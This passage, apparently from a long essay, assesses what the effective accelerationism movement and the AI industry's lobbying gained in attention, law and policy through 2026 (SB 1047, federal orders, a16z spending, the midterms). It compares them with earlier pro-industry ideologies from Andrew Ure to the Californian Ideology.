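Attention is the gain that e/acc most clearly caused. By the end of 2023 Jezos had about 50,000 followers, Musk was praising his memes and Altman was joking with him online. Fridman interviewed him back to back with Jeff Bezos, an invitation that the founder of a young hardware start-up with no product on sale would not normally get. Lonsdale introduced his listeners to both the movement and Extropic in the same episode. Verdon had planned for some kind of attention, telling Forbes that anyone creating an ideology in the age of social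 media has to design it to go viral.

Verdon's co-author, bayeslord, has fewer visible gains from the movement. In the Fridman interview, Verdon said that bayeslord was still anonymous and that he hoped it would stay that way. An anonymous person can still get private introductions or investments, but can't openly use the movement to build a career.

In November 2023, supporters held a party called "Keep AI Open" at a San Francisco nightclub, where the musician Grimes played and a banner read "Accelerate or Die". Sellers have offered shirts and hats with the movement's slogans, and traders have created several cryptocurrency tokens called EACC. Anyone can issue a token with any name in a few minutes, so a token's name alone doesn't show that the founders approved of it or profited from it. No public evidence seems to connect Verdon or bayeslord to these tokens, and Verdon's NFT business was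 a separate project.

A token can become valuable without the involvement of the people it is named after. In late 2024 a group of developers launched ai16z, an investment project named after the venture firm a16z and run partly by an AI character based on Andreessen. Its token was briefly worth more than $2 billion in total. The firm asked the developers to stop using the name, and they changed it in January 2025. E/acc's tokens have been far smaller, and enthusiasm for cryptocurrency and AI would have produced many other tokens even without e/acc's.

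### Ridicule and exposure

Reason noted that detractors called Jezos "unhinged" and "absolutely toxic for the AI discourse". Other people on Twitter found the movement funny. One post quoted by Studio Dirt treated it like a band with pretentious fans and challenged Jezos to "name 10 e/acc forks". Such ridicule probably did Verdon little harm and may have helped him, since his method depended on strong reactions.

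Exposure hurt him more. He told Fridman that reporters had searched company filings and his private Facebook account. He had to disclose the company earlier than he wanted to, and he could no longer freely try out ideas that his investors and employees might dislike. He then spent much of the following year giving interviews under his own name, which brought Extropic publicity that a small chip company could hardly have bought.

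The movement's tone may also have hurt its cause. The columnist Ezra Klein, quoted by Fortune, described the wider "reactionary futurism" as "accelerationist in affect but decelerationist in practice", because its contempt for the rest of society turns people against growth. If he is right, investors who want public support for building things would have done better with a more respectful philosophy.

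Verdon's reputation may keep some people from applying to Extropic. When Greer told a man at the Berkeley conference that he planned to interview Verdon, the man was alarmed that Greer would give Verdon a platform. Verdon said that people there think of him as evil until they meet him and find a "warm Canadian". Some of the engineers who worry most about AI are also very good at building it, and Verdon can't meet them all.

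## What the industry gained in law and policy

Verdon believes his campaign against the fear of AI worked. "And we won, right?" he told Greer in a June 2026 interview that Hsu published in July. "At least for now." He also said things would have gone badly if nobody had done this.

Lobbyists and donors may have won the same result without any philosophy, or competition with China and Trump's election may have been enough by themselves. These explanations overlap, since a philosophy can persuade an investor who then hires a lobbyist, but they should leave different evidence. If e/acc changed officials' minds, the reasons they gave should include its arguments. If lobbying mattered most, decisions should follow lobbyists' visits and favor their clients. If the election was enough, politicians should have promised the policy before e/acc's supporters or the lobbyists reached them.

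### California's veto

In 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Developers would also have needed a way to switch off any model they directly controlled. Mowshowitz, in thezvi, thought most of this amounted to having a safety policy, disclosing it to the state and following it. But Congress had passed no such law, so the bill would have set a standard for the whole country. Brice (2024), in *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, describes the technology industry's campaign against the bill as intense.

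Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the largest models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it would apply strict rules to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone was using the model in a risky setting. A legislature that acted on these objections might regulate more companies, including start-ups. Newsom added that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he disagreed with anyone who said there was "no problem here to solve", which was almost exactly what many e/acc supporters had been saying.

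Newsom may have had reasons beyond those in his veto message. He pointed out that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, which is a good reason for a governor to listen to them. Google, Meta and OpenAI, three of the largest, opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi, a senior Democrat and former Speaker of the US House of Representatives. E/acc's network also opposed it. Garry Tan's Y Combinator organised a letter against the bill from more than a hundred start-up founders, and a16z paid a Sacramento lobbying firm $129,750 in 2023 and 2024 to fight it, according to the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group critical of corporate influence. But given the opposition from Pelosi and the three large companies, Newsom might well have vetoed the bill even without e/acc.

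The victory also lasted only a year. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It is milder than SB 1047, but a16z had paid the same lobbying firm to oppose it.

### Trump's election and the federal orders

Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The Revolving Door Project notes that Andreessen and his circle had urged him to do so. But Trump had promised this at a rally in Iowa in December 2023, seven months before Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed him, and his complaint then was about censorship. The change of government seems enough to explain this decision.

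Andreessen helped Trump win, but only slightly. He gave $4.5 million to a group supporting Trump and $844,600 to a joint fund for the campaign and the Republican Party. Trump's side spent more than a billion dollars on the election.

The new administration echoed e/acc most clearly on regulatory capture. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. When a large established company asks for safety rules, he said, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. Andreessen had made the same argument about "bootleggers" in 2023, but Vance could have learned it elsewhere, since he had been a venture capitalist and economists had made the point for decades. Officials also had a newer reason to regulate American companies lightly, because a few weeks before the summit the Chinese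 company DeepSeek had released a cheap model that rivalled American ones.

Altman's change of position is harder to attribute. He suggested licensing to senators in May 2023, but two years later he told them that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. Verdon could claim to have persuaded him, but so could a lobbyist or a China hawk. OpenAI also had far more to lose from a delay by then.

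The evidence that the industry's people gained influence is stronger than the evidence that its ideas did. In December 2024 Andreessen said he was spending half his time at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida estate, helping to choose staff and shape policy. Sriram Krishnan, a general partner at a16z for four years, advised the White House on AI until June 2026. Scott Kupor, a managing partner there for more than 16 years, runs the federal personnel office. When senior officials consider a move that would affect AI companies, the first outsider they call is regularly a16z's chief lobbyist, Collin McCune, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026).

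According to the Revolving Door Project, a former official told Bloomberg that McCune could veto any AI proposal. This is one person's description, and it is hard to reconcile with the government's restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in June 2026. But the firm clearly had unusual access. The founders of e/acc had nothing comparable, and neither Verdon nor bayeslord seems to have held a government post.

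### The attempt to override state laws

After Biden's order was revoked, the industry's main goal was preemption, meaning federal action that blocks or overrides state laws. In 2025 a16z, OpenAI and other companies backed a ten-year freeze on state AI rules, according to The American Bazaar. The House passed a version in May as part of Trump's budget bill, but the Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

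By then the industry had money, access to the White House, a friendly president and the argument about China, but it could not keep the votes of Republican senators. Many Republican governors and state attorneys general had objected because they wanted to keep their states' own laws, especially those protecting children. Competition with China, a change of government and e/acc were not enough to win the industry everything it wanted.

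In December 2025 Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to challenge "cumbersome" state AI rules. The order is the best evidence for the lobbying explanation. Bloomberg reported that a16z had helped influence its contents, and a month earlier Andreessen had written on X, "A 50-state patchwork is a startup killer." But a president cannot cancel a state law by order; Congress must pass a law or a court must strike the state's law down.

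The same month, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act, a safety law for developers of advanced AI. According to the Revolving Door Project, lobbying by a16z, OpenAI and others had narrowed it considerably. The federal health department, which a16z had also lobbied, proposed to drop a rule that makes developers of medical-records software disclose how they built and tested their AI tools and what risks the tools pose to patients. Hardly anyone on X was arguing about medical-records software, so e/acc probably doesn't explain the proposal, but a specialist lobbyist might have made a real difference.

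### What a16z spent

American companies have to report their federal lobbying spending, and political committees have to name most of their large donors. The American Bazaar gives a16z's lobbying totals for 2023 and 2024. The Revolving Door Project puts the 2023 to 2025 total at $6.24 million, and subtracting the first two years leaves about $3.5 million for 2025. The donations in the table went to Leading the Future, a network of political committees that campaigns for light AI regulation. The donation dates come from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page on Molly White's spending tracker.

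| Date | Spending | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | a16z's federal lobbying | $950,000 |
| 2024 | a16z's federal lobbying | $1.8 million |
| 2025 | a16z's federal lobbying | about $3.5 million |
| January to March 2026 | a16z's federal lobbying | $660,000 |
| 22 August 2025 | Andreessen and Horowitz to Leading the Future | $12.5 million each |
| 12 September 2025 | Greg and Anna Brockman to Leading the Future | $12.5 million each |
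| 11 February 2026 | Andreessen and Horowitz to Leading the Future | $12.5 million each |

Greg Brockman is OpenAI's president, and Anna Brockman is his wife. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* lists a single sum of $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz's two founders, all of it given personally, though some accounts list money from Andreessen and money from his firm separately. By May 2026 the firm had given more than $115.5 million to political committees of all kinds, according to a New York Times count cited in Engadget's *Andreessen Horowitz is the midterm elections' biggest donor*. Much of that went to cryptocurrency groups.

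These are large sums for a venture firm. During the part of 2025 when a16z spent $1.49 million on lobbying, Sequoia Capital spent $120,000, General Catalyst spent $500,000, and the trade association for the whole venture industry spent slightly less than a16z. The firm's lobbying budget grew rapidly while e/acc was spreading, but ChatGPT, the government's cases against cryptocurrency companies and a16z's move into defence all gave it more to lobby about.

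Money was also spent against some of the industry's gains, and anyone who thinks money explains those gains has to consider that spending too. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on lobbying between April and June 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). That is about three times what a16z had spent in the previous quarter, and AI safety standards were among the subjects Anthropic lobbied on.

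### The Little Tech agenda

Andreessen wrote about technology for politicians as well as for e/acc's sympathisers. On 5 July 2024, nine months after his manifesto, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) published *The Little Tech Agenda*, which set out what their firm wanted from Washington. "Little Tech" is their name for start-ups, as opposed to established giants. They promised to support politicians who helped start-ups and oppose those who did not, regardless of party.

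They left out the techno-capital machine, the patron saints, the list of enemies and the 50 billion people. They did not call the market an intelligence or describe slowing AI as murder. They also used nothing distinctive from the Notes, such as thermodynamics, the will of the universe or minds without bodies, and the word "accelerate" does not appear.

The remaining arguments were mostly ordinary economics. Andreessen and Horowitz argued that big companies use regulation to keep out new competitors, that productivity has grown too slowly since the 1970s, and that politics turns nasty when the economy stops growing. Andreessen had made much the same argument about growth to Jezos and bayeslord in early 2023. Andreessen and Horowitz also asked for more nuclear power, a remnant of the old enthusiasm for energy.

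In their agenda, Andreessen and Horowitz also shifted the focus from civilisation, the subject of the Notes, to America, its armed forces, its middle-class jobs and its rivalry with "a hostile China". They hoped for a "Second American Century". They credited long-term government spending on research with part of America's success and, despite their distrust of central direction, wanted the whole government to help American technology companies abroad. In its later advice on the White House's AI action plan, a16z again based its arguments on start-ups, competitiveness and China.

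Andreessen, one of the movement's most powerful admirers, left out e/acc's cosmic claims, evidently because he thought he would do better without them. This counts against the idea that those claims persuaded legislators. It does not show that he disbelieved them, since a Catholic who asks a city council for hospital funding has no need to mention the Trinity. If e/acc had an effect in Washington, it probably came through the economic arguments, which a16z could have made without e/acc.

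Two of the agenda's complaints suit an investor better than an effective accelerationist. The first is about a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains, which are increases in the value of shares the owner has not yet sold. Andreessen and Horowitz said the tax would "absolutely kill" start-ups and the venture firms that fund them. The second is that regulators were stopping big companies from buying start-ups. Venture investors often make their money from such sales, so they need Google and Microsoft as buyers even while campaigning against them. Someone who took the Notes' argument for variety seriously would have mixed feelings about letting the largest companies buy their potential rivals.

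Tech Policy Press called the agenda self-serving and said it opposed a Federal Trade Commission that prevents outright fraud. The claim about fraud goes too far, since Andreessen and Horowitz complained about heavy-handed investigations and never defended fraud, though they also proposed no new protection for customers. A year later, a16z took a more careful position in *The Little Tech Agenda for AI* (Perault and McCune, 2025), which argued that the law should punish harmful uses of AI and leave the development of models alone, the kind of rule that Hayek's argument favours.

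a16z has not got everything it asked for. Its agenda called for more skilled immigration, but the administration its founders supported then introduced a $100,000 visa fee.

### The 2026 midterms

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. It is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It funds one affiliate that backs Democrats and another that backs Republicans. It planned to follow David Sacks's approach to regulation, according to Fortune (2025). The network told NOTUS that it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Official filings show only about $50 million of that at the main committee, and the network also includes a non-profit that does not have to name its donors.

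The network's spending could only have affected what came after its launch. Trump revoked Biden's order seven months before the network existed, and the Senate rejected the freeze on state laws the month before the launch.

Leading the Future's most expensive fight was a Democratic congressional primary in New York City in June 2026. It spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future kept an opponent out of Congress without gaining a clear ally.

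The network spent $4.8 million, its most in any competitive race, on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for a Senate seat in South Carolina. She lost in November to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline." Most of the Republicans whom either AI network supported in the closest races also lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

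White's *Election results* found that cryptocurrency and AI groups got the result they wanted in 80 of the 88 seats where they had spent money in the primaries. This doesn't show that the money changed who won, because a donor can achieve a high success rate by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. Leading the Future spent most of its general election money on safe seats. Such donations may still be useful, because a grateful member of Congress is more likely to return a donor's call.

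Spending can also frighten politicians it doesn't target. A legislator who saw $8 million spent to defeat Bores might decide to leave AI alone. This effect would be hard to detect, because legislators don't announce the bills they were afraid to write. But it cannot have been very strong, since by early December members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate advanced AI.

### Different companies, different rules

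Large AI companies and start-ups wanted different rules. Large companies can afford lawyers and safety staff, so one national law may suit them better than many state laws, even if it is fairly strict. Start-ups would rather be exempt. SB 1047 would have exempted nearly all of them, which makes their opposition to the bill look more like solidarity or worry about the future than an attempt to protect themselves. Some start-ups also feared losing free models to build on.

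Developers of open models can't switch off copies that people have downloaded or supervise how they are used. SB 1047's shutdown rule covered only models that a company directly controlled, but open developers still worried about liability for altered copies. No legislature had passed a law that settled the question in their favour.

Chipmakers care most about where they can sell. Nvidia and AMD raised their lobbying budgets in 2025 while Intel and Qualcomm cut theirs substantially, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Nvidia and AMD, which make the processors AI companies most want, gained when Trump relaxed controls on sales to China, though American AI laboratories may have lost.

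These interests conflicted in Illinois in 2026 over SB 315, a bill similar to New York's RAISE Act. Leading the Future's non-profit affiliate supported it, while the American Innovators Network, a start-up group that a16z also backs, criticised it. A Puck journalist quoted by the Revolving Door Project thought a16z was hedging its bets. The two groups may instead have had different supporters to please, since OpenAI's president is a major donor to Leading the Future. Either way, a strict accelerationist would have struggled to support the bill.

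### The accord and the bills in Congress

Verdon's qualification, "at least for now", looked sensible by late 2026. On 29 September AI companies signed voluntary commitments with Trump, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Six of them, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

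SB 1047 would also have required outside audits. Google, Meta and OpenAI fought that bill in 2024, but two years later they agreed to audits in a voluntary accord with a president whom many accelerationists had supported. The accord is much weaker than a law, because a company that breaks it faces no fixed penalty. Verdon predicted in 2023 that demand from customers would be enough to make companies hire auditors. He was right that they would do so without a law, but it took pressure from the government as well as the market.

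The proposals in Congress go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, the licensing system Andreessen warned about in 2023. The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is milder and sets no binding federal safety standards. None would override stronger state laws, so the industry would get a federal regulator without the preemption it had wanted in return.

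Congress has passed none of these bills, and Trump told foreign leaders in November that America opposed "any form of robust regulation". The industry has therefore kept much of what it gained in 2025, but it has not turned those gains into a lasting federal law. A later president could reverse Trump's orders as quickly as Trump reversed Biden's.

### Public opinion and Klein's objection

Federal AI regulation became looser in 2025 although the public wanted it to be stricter, which is not what one would expect if policy follows common opinions, as Verdon believes. In a Gallup survey that spring, 80% of American adults said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. The Pew Research Center had found in 2024 that 58% worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% worried more that it would go too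 far. E/acc may have influenced founders, investors and a few officials, but it did not persuade the public, and influence over a small elite is hard to separate from lobbying.

In an October 2023 New York Times column about Andreessen's manifesto, Ezra Klein argued that the movement's contempt turns people against growth, which would hurt its cause more than merely failing to persuade them. He said that building a better future depends on trust, because people have to accept new power lines, factories and machines in their lives. They are less likely to do so if the people promoting these things treat everyone else as weak or as an enemy.

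Voters have turned against some kinds of growth. Stan reports that on the day Graham lost in South Carolina, they rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. But most of them had probably never read the manifesto or heard of e/acc. Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) describes growing concern about energy costs and jobs, and someone who expects a higher electricity bill can dislike a data centre without knowing Andreessen's views.

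The timing also counts against blaming the movement for much of the public's concern about AI. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in late 2022 to 52% in August 2023, two months before the manifesto, and was still about 50% in 2025. ChatGPT, released just before the increase, is a much likelier cause than e/acc's rudeness.

Klein's objection is more convincing when applied to possible allies, and he is one of them. In 2025 he and the journalist Derek Thompson published *Abundance*, which urges American governments to make it much easier to build homes, clean energy and new technology. Andreessen had asked for most of that in *It's Time to Build*. A movement that wanted Democratic votes for faster building might have started with readers like Klein, but the manifesto gave him a reason to write against it.

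## Comparison with earlier ideologies that favoured industry

Brian Merchant told 404 Media that the ideology in Andreessen's manifesto is about 200 years old. He was thinking of the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines between 1811 and 1816. Merchant says they objected to how the first industrial capitalists used technology, not to technology itself. That use forced them into factories to compete for lower and lower wages. The government sided with the owners, sending thousands of soldiers to the textile districts and making machine-breaking a capital crime in 1812.

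Similar arguments for industry have appeared several times since, and we know how most of those episodes ended. For each one we can ask who wrote the doctrine, who paid to spread it, which law of nature or history it rested on, what its supporters wanted from government, what they got, and whether they believed the doctrine themselves.

### Andrew Ure and the factories

In 1835 the Scottish chemist Andrew Ure, in *The Philosophy of Manufactures*, defended the new cotton mills against people who wanted Parliament to regulate them. He had toured the mills for several months, partly for his health, and thanked the owners for their hospitality. There seems to be no record that they paid him. His publisher, Charles Knight, had published Charles Babbage's book on machinery three years earlier, and History of Information suggests that publicity about the factory laws had made the public curious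 about manufacturing. Knight could therefore have expected the book to sell without a subsidy.

Complaints about the mills were much older than the book. Lancashire magistrates had asked doctors to investigate in 1784, according to *The Industrial Revolution*, an economic history. In 1832 workers told a parliamentary committee under Michael Sadler about very long hours and beatings, though even Friedrich Engels, a critic of mill owners, thought Sadler's report was one-sided. The Factory Act of 1833 barred most textile mills from employing children under nine, limited those under 13 to eight hours a day and provided for four inspectors.

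Ure thought mechanical science favoured factory owners. He argued that every improvement in machinery tends to replace skilled men with women and children, or to make human labour unnecessary. According to the encyclopedia entry *Ure, Andrew*, he considered factory workers better off than they would have been farming tiny plots, but ignored their complaints about pay and living conditions. Ure blamed much of the hostility to factories on the envy of "one ancient and powerful order", the landed aristocracy.

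He had a point about rival interests, since some landowners supported factory laws while manufacturers were attacking the grain tariffs that kept landowners rich. The economist Howard Marvel argued in 1977 that the owners of large steam-powered mills also gained from the 1833 act because it hurt their smaller competitors. Those mills used water wheels, which stopped when rivers ran low, and made up the lost time with very long days. Andreessen makes a similar argument about large AI companies and licensing.

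Ure's book came too late to stop the act, and the owners won little afterwards. In 1836 the government tried to let mills make 12-year-olds work longer hours, but it dropped the plan after winning a Commons vote by only two. Parliament restricted working hours further in 1844 and 1847.

Ure was probably sincere, because he wrote things that a hired publicist would have cut. Engineers had developed an automatic spinning machine after owners asked for a way to defeat strikes, and Ure concluded that "the refractory hand of labour will always be taught docility". Karl Marx later quoted such passages against the owners. The post-human passages in the Notes also gave critics something to quote, so they are similar evidence of sincerity.

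### Spencer, Carnegie and the survival of the fittest

The English philosopher Herbert Spencer, who coined "survival of the fittest" in 1864, also started from physics. In *First Principles* (1862) he derived evolution from the "persistence of force", roughly the conservation of energy. He thought stars, species and societies all develop from simple and uniform to complex and varied, and that society would reach a happy balance if governments did not interfere. While Spencer was developing this theory, the physicist John Tyndall told him that all life will end when the universe reaches equilibrium. Spencer admitted that this staggered him and left him in low spirits for days, but he didn't change his politics. Verdon starts from the second law of thermodynamics, which implies the equilibrium that upset Spencer, and reaches a similar view of regulation.

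Spencer had been a railway engineer and a journalist. Readers paid for his philosophical books in advance by subscription, and when the money ran short in the 1860s, American admirers raised about $7,000 for him. But at a New York banquet in his honour in 1882, he told an audience full of successful businessmen that Americans worked too hard.

The steelmaker Andrew Carnegie attended that banquet and considered himself Spencer's disciple. In his essay "Wealth" (1889), he admitted that competition could be hard on individuals but called it best for the human race because it ensured the survival of the fittest. Few millionaires would have liked his conclusion that the rich should live modestly and give their fortunes away before they die, and that the state should tax large estates heavily. Carnegie gave away about $350 million, most of what he had. Molly White asked where to find the billionaires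 whose philosophy made them give up their fortunes, and Carnegie comes close to being one.

Carnegie was less consistent in business. In 1886 he had defended workers' right to form unions and condemned taking a striker's job. Six years later his company set out to break the union at its Homestead steelworks, and about ten people died when workers fought the company's hired guards. Spencer wanted free trade, but Carnegie supported tariffs on foreign steel for most of his career and did not say the industry could do without them until 1908, after he had sold his company. Taken alone, his gifts and his company's actions at Homestead would lead to opposite conclusions about his sincerity.

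Historians doubt that many other businessmen shared his philosophy. Richard Hofstadter made the link between business and "Social Darwinism" famous in a 1944 book. But in 1959 Irvin Wyllie looked at what business leaders of the period had said and found that few used Darwin or Spencer. They usually attributed success to hard work, thrift and Christian character. Robert Bannister went further in 1979 and argued that "Social Darwinist" was mostly a label that reformers applied to their opponents. Katja Grace similarly suspects that e/acc owes much of its fame to the people it upsets.

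Spencer's influence on law is also unclear. In 1905 the Supreme Court struck down a New York law that limited bakers to 60 hours a week. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes objected that the Constitution does not enact Spencer's early book *Social Statics*, but the majority had relied on freedom of contract and never mentioned Spencer. Congress created a federal estate tax in 1916, as Carnegie had wanted, but it needed revenue and probably would have done so without him.

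### The manufacturers' campaign for free enterprise

The clearest example of a paid campaign is the one that the National Association of Manufacturers (NAM), an American trade association, ran in the 1930s against President Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal. It especially opposed the 1935 Wagner Act, which protected workers' right to form unions. According to figures that a Senate committee obtained, NAM spent about $36,000 on public relations in 1934. In 1937 it spent about $793,000 (roughly $18 million in today's money), more than half of its income.

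*The Big Myth* (2023), by Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, describes the publicity campaign of the National Association of Manufacturers. The association's publicists put up billboards, made films and produced *The American Family Robinson*, a radio serial in which a sensible small-town newspaper editor explained what was wrong with radical economic schemes. They later taught that American freedom stood on a tripod of representative democracy, civil and religious liberty, and free enterprise, and that if one leg broke, the others would fall. This supposed law of history looks false, since Britain nationalised its coal mines and railways after 1945 and went on holding free elections.

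Oreskes and Conway also describe how business-friendly publishers spread Friedrich Hayek's ideas in the 1940s. *Reader's Digest* printed a short version of *The Road to Serfdom* for a mass readership, and General Motors distributed a cartoon version. Both versions left out most of what Hayek had said in favour of some regulation. Andreessen treated Nick Land's work similarly. He kept Land's image of a machine that never stops but left out his idea that it discards people.

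The campaign failed at first. Roosevelt won 46 of 48 states in 1936, and the Wagner Act survived. In 1947 Congress restricted unions through the Taft-Hartley Act, which the association had sought. But by then a huge wave of strikes had angered the public, and voters had given Republicans control of Congress. Oreskes and Conway argue that the campaign had its greatest effect over decades by teaching Americans to distrust government. That may be right, but the manufacturers' contribution is hard to measure because so many other people were making the same case.

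The scripts are weak evidence of belief, because publicists wrote them for a client. Some of the businessmen behind the campaign clearly believed in it. J. Howard Pew, the president of Sun Oil, spent much of his own money on free-market causes for decades. But the association had long supported protective tariffs, so its members' enthusiasm for free markets was limited when it came to foreign competition.

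### A Magna Carta for cyberspace

In August 1994, the Progress and Freedom Foundation, a Washington think tank with close ties to the Republican politician Newt Gingrich, published *Cyberspace and the American Dream*, a manifesto for the internet age. In it, Dyson, Gilder and colleagues (1994) divided history into three waves, driven first by land and farm labour, then by machines and mass industry, and finally by knowledge. They wrote that the Third Wave "will arrive" whatever anyone does, but they also told political leaders to hasten it. E/acc's founders face the same puzzle of why an unstoppable process needs supporters.

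They wanted the government to help by "massively deregulating" telecommunications and computing. It would replace controls on prices and market entry with antitrust law, let companies write off equipment faster for tax purposes, and clearly define private property in cyberspace. They expected government to shrink by perhaps half, but thought getting there would take more government activity than at any time since the New Deal.

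Much of the foundation's money came from companies with an interest in these questions. *Cyberspace Inc and the Robber Baron Age* (Richard Moore, 1995) quotes David Corn of The Nation, who listed AT&T, BellSouth, Turner Broadcasting and Cox Cable among the donors, along with drug companies, military contractors and Wired magazine. (The foundation advertised the manifesto in Wired that December, according to *The future of network politics* (Agre, 1994).) The journalist Brock Meeks found that the foundation raised $611,000 in the year to March 1994 and $1.07 million in the rest of 1994, when a Republican victory in Congress was starting to look likely. It spent $483,000 on a college course that Gingrich taught. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that drug, biotechnology and medical device companies gave more than $400,000 for a project on restructuring the Food and Drug Administration,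 which regulates them (*Conservative think tanks gain influence and reshape social issues debate, report says*).

Moore argues that the manifesto talked about individual freedom but would have handed power to telephone and cable companies. He is right about one important passage. Dyson and colleagues praised competition, then complained that the government was forcing phone and cable companies to compete when it should let them build a network together. Donors in both industries could have profited from that. But Moore exaggerates when he says that nothing in the document protects privacy or other individual freedoms. Dyson and colleagues objected to the "clipper chip", a device that would have let the government read encrypted messages, and listed privacy among the rights that the law needed to define.

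He also repeats a claim by Mark Stahlman, a technology analyst, that a member of the foundation's staff wrote the text and that none of the four listed authors worked on it directly. If so, their signatures would be weaker evidence of what they believed. But according to a closing note, major passages came from the authors' copyrighted works, and at least two of the four had held these views for years. Alvin Toffler had published *The Third Wave* in 1980. George Gilder believed his forecasts so firmly that he invested in the telecommunications companies he praised, and he lost most of his money when their shares collapsed after 2000. That is better evidence of sincerity than anything similar we have for Andreessen.

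### What the Telecommunications Act gave the industry

Congress passed the Telecommunications Act in February 1996 by 91 votes to 5 in the Senate and 414 to 16 in the House. *The Fallout From the Telecommunications Act of 1996* (Wexler, 2005), a report for the campaign group Common Cause, lists what each industry received: Congress freed cable companies from price controls, removed the national limit on how many radio stations one company could own, and gave television broadcasters digital licences that might have raised up to $70 billion at auction.

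Dyson and colleagues had asked for some of this in their manifesto, especially the end of cable price controls, which they compared to confiscation. But they had also treated the old television networks as relics and warned against giving them new protection. The broadcasters got free licences anyway, which suggests that lobbyists mattered more than the philosophy. In *The law of unintended consequences*, Susan Ness, one of the regulators who had to carry out the act, describes many of its central provisions as "carrots" that won the support of major companies, or at least stopped them from opposing it.

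The timing also weakens the case that the manifesto influenced the 1996 act. The Democratic-controlled House passed a telecommunications bill 423 to 4 in June 1994, two months before the manifesto appeared, but the bill failed in the Senate. Wexler says the 1996 act was more deregulatory because Republicans had taken over Congress, and Gingrich and his allies welcomed broadcasting lobbyists warmly. A cable television owner who also sold internet access advised Gingrich without pay while Congress was rewriting the law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democrats Accuse Gingrich of Conflict Over Adviser* (1995). The Center for Public Integrity found that 13 of the 15 staff members most involved in drafting the act later became lobbyists.

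Supporters of the act had promised cheaper services, but cable prices rose by about 47% between 1996 and 2003, while prices in general rose by 17%. Wexler blames deregulation and the mergers that followed. In 2000, before the worst of the telecommunications crash, the economist Thomas Hazlett wrote in *Economic and Political Consequences of the 1996 Telecommunications Act* that the act seemed to be encouraging competition in important parts of the telephone and cable markets. Some of the rise in cable prices may reflect the extra channels that subscribers received, but the public still did not get the large savings that supporters had predicted.

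### The Californian Ideology and its return

The English media theorists Barbrook and Cameron (1995) named the outlook behind the manifesto in *The Californian Ideology*. They described it as a mixture of cybernetics, free-market economics and hippie libertarianism. In their account, its believers treated the market as a law of nature and thought that any government that interfered would only hurt itself, so they considered political debate about the future pointless. Barbrook and Cameron also noticed that believers in the same technology could expect opposite results. The writer Howard Rheingold thought online communities would replace corporate capitalism with a "gift economy", while Gingrich and the Tofflers thought everyone would become a free trader.

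Barbrook and Cameron's main objection was that the state had paid for much of California's success. The federal government had spent billions on planes, missiles and electronics from Californian companies. When Japanese chip makers threatened to take over the market, American ones joined a government-backed cartel. Barbrook and Cameron preferred the French approach, in which the state telephone company gave households free terminals for Minitel, an online service. Louis Rossetto, who ran Wired, replied that they did not understand economics and that European state technology projects had almost all been disasters. Both sides could cite Minitel, which brought online services to millions of French people years before the web did, but lost to the internet, which had begun as an American government project, and closed in 2012.

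They also mentioned that some European artists and academics were taking up the "post-human" philosophy of the Extropians. So e/acc's strangest idea was already circulating alongside its economics almost 30 years earlier. The outlook also didn't need a central office to spread. Hepp, Schmitz and Schneider link its spread around the world to technology movements and "pioneer communities", which seems closer to e/acc than to the manufacturers' campaign.

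Andreessen became famous in those years as a co-founder of Netscape. Dave Karpf argues in *Why can't our tech billionaires learn anything new?* that Andreessen's manifesto repeats Rossetto's claim from that time that only pessimism and fear could hold technology back. Karpf is more forgiving of Rossetto's version because the Cold War had just ended, the commercial internet was too young to have a record, and technology was still a small industry. By 2023 there were 30 years of results to examine. Karpf calls Andreessen's optimism a "shield" because it encourages the public to judge technology billionaires by their ambitions instead of by what they have done.

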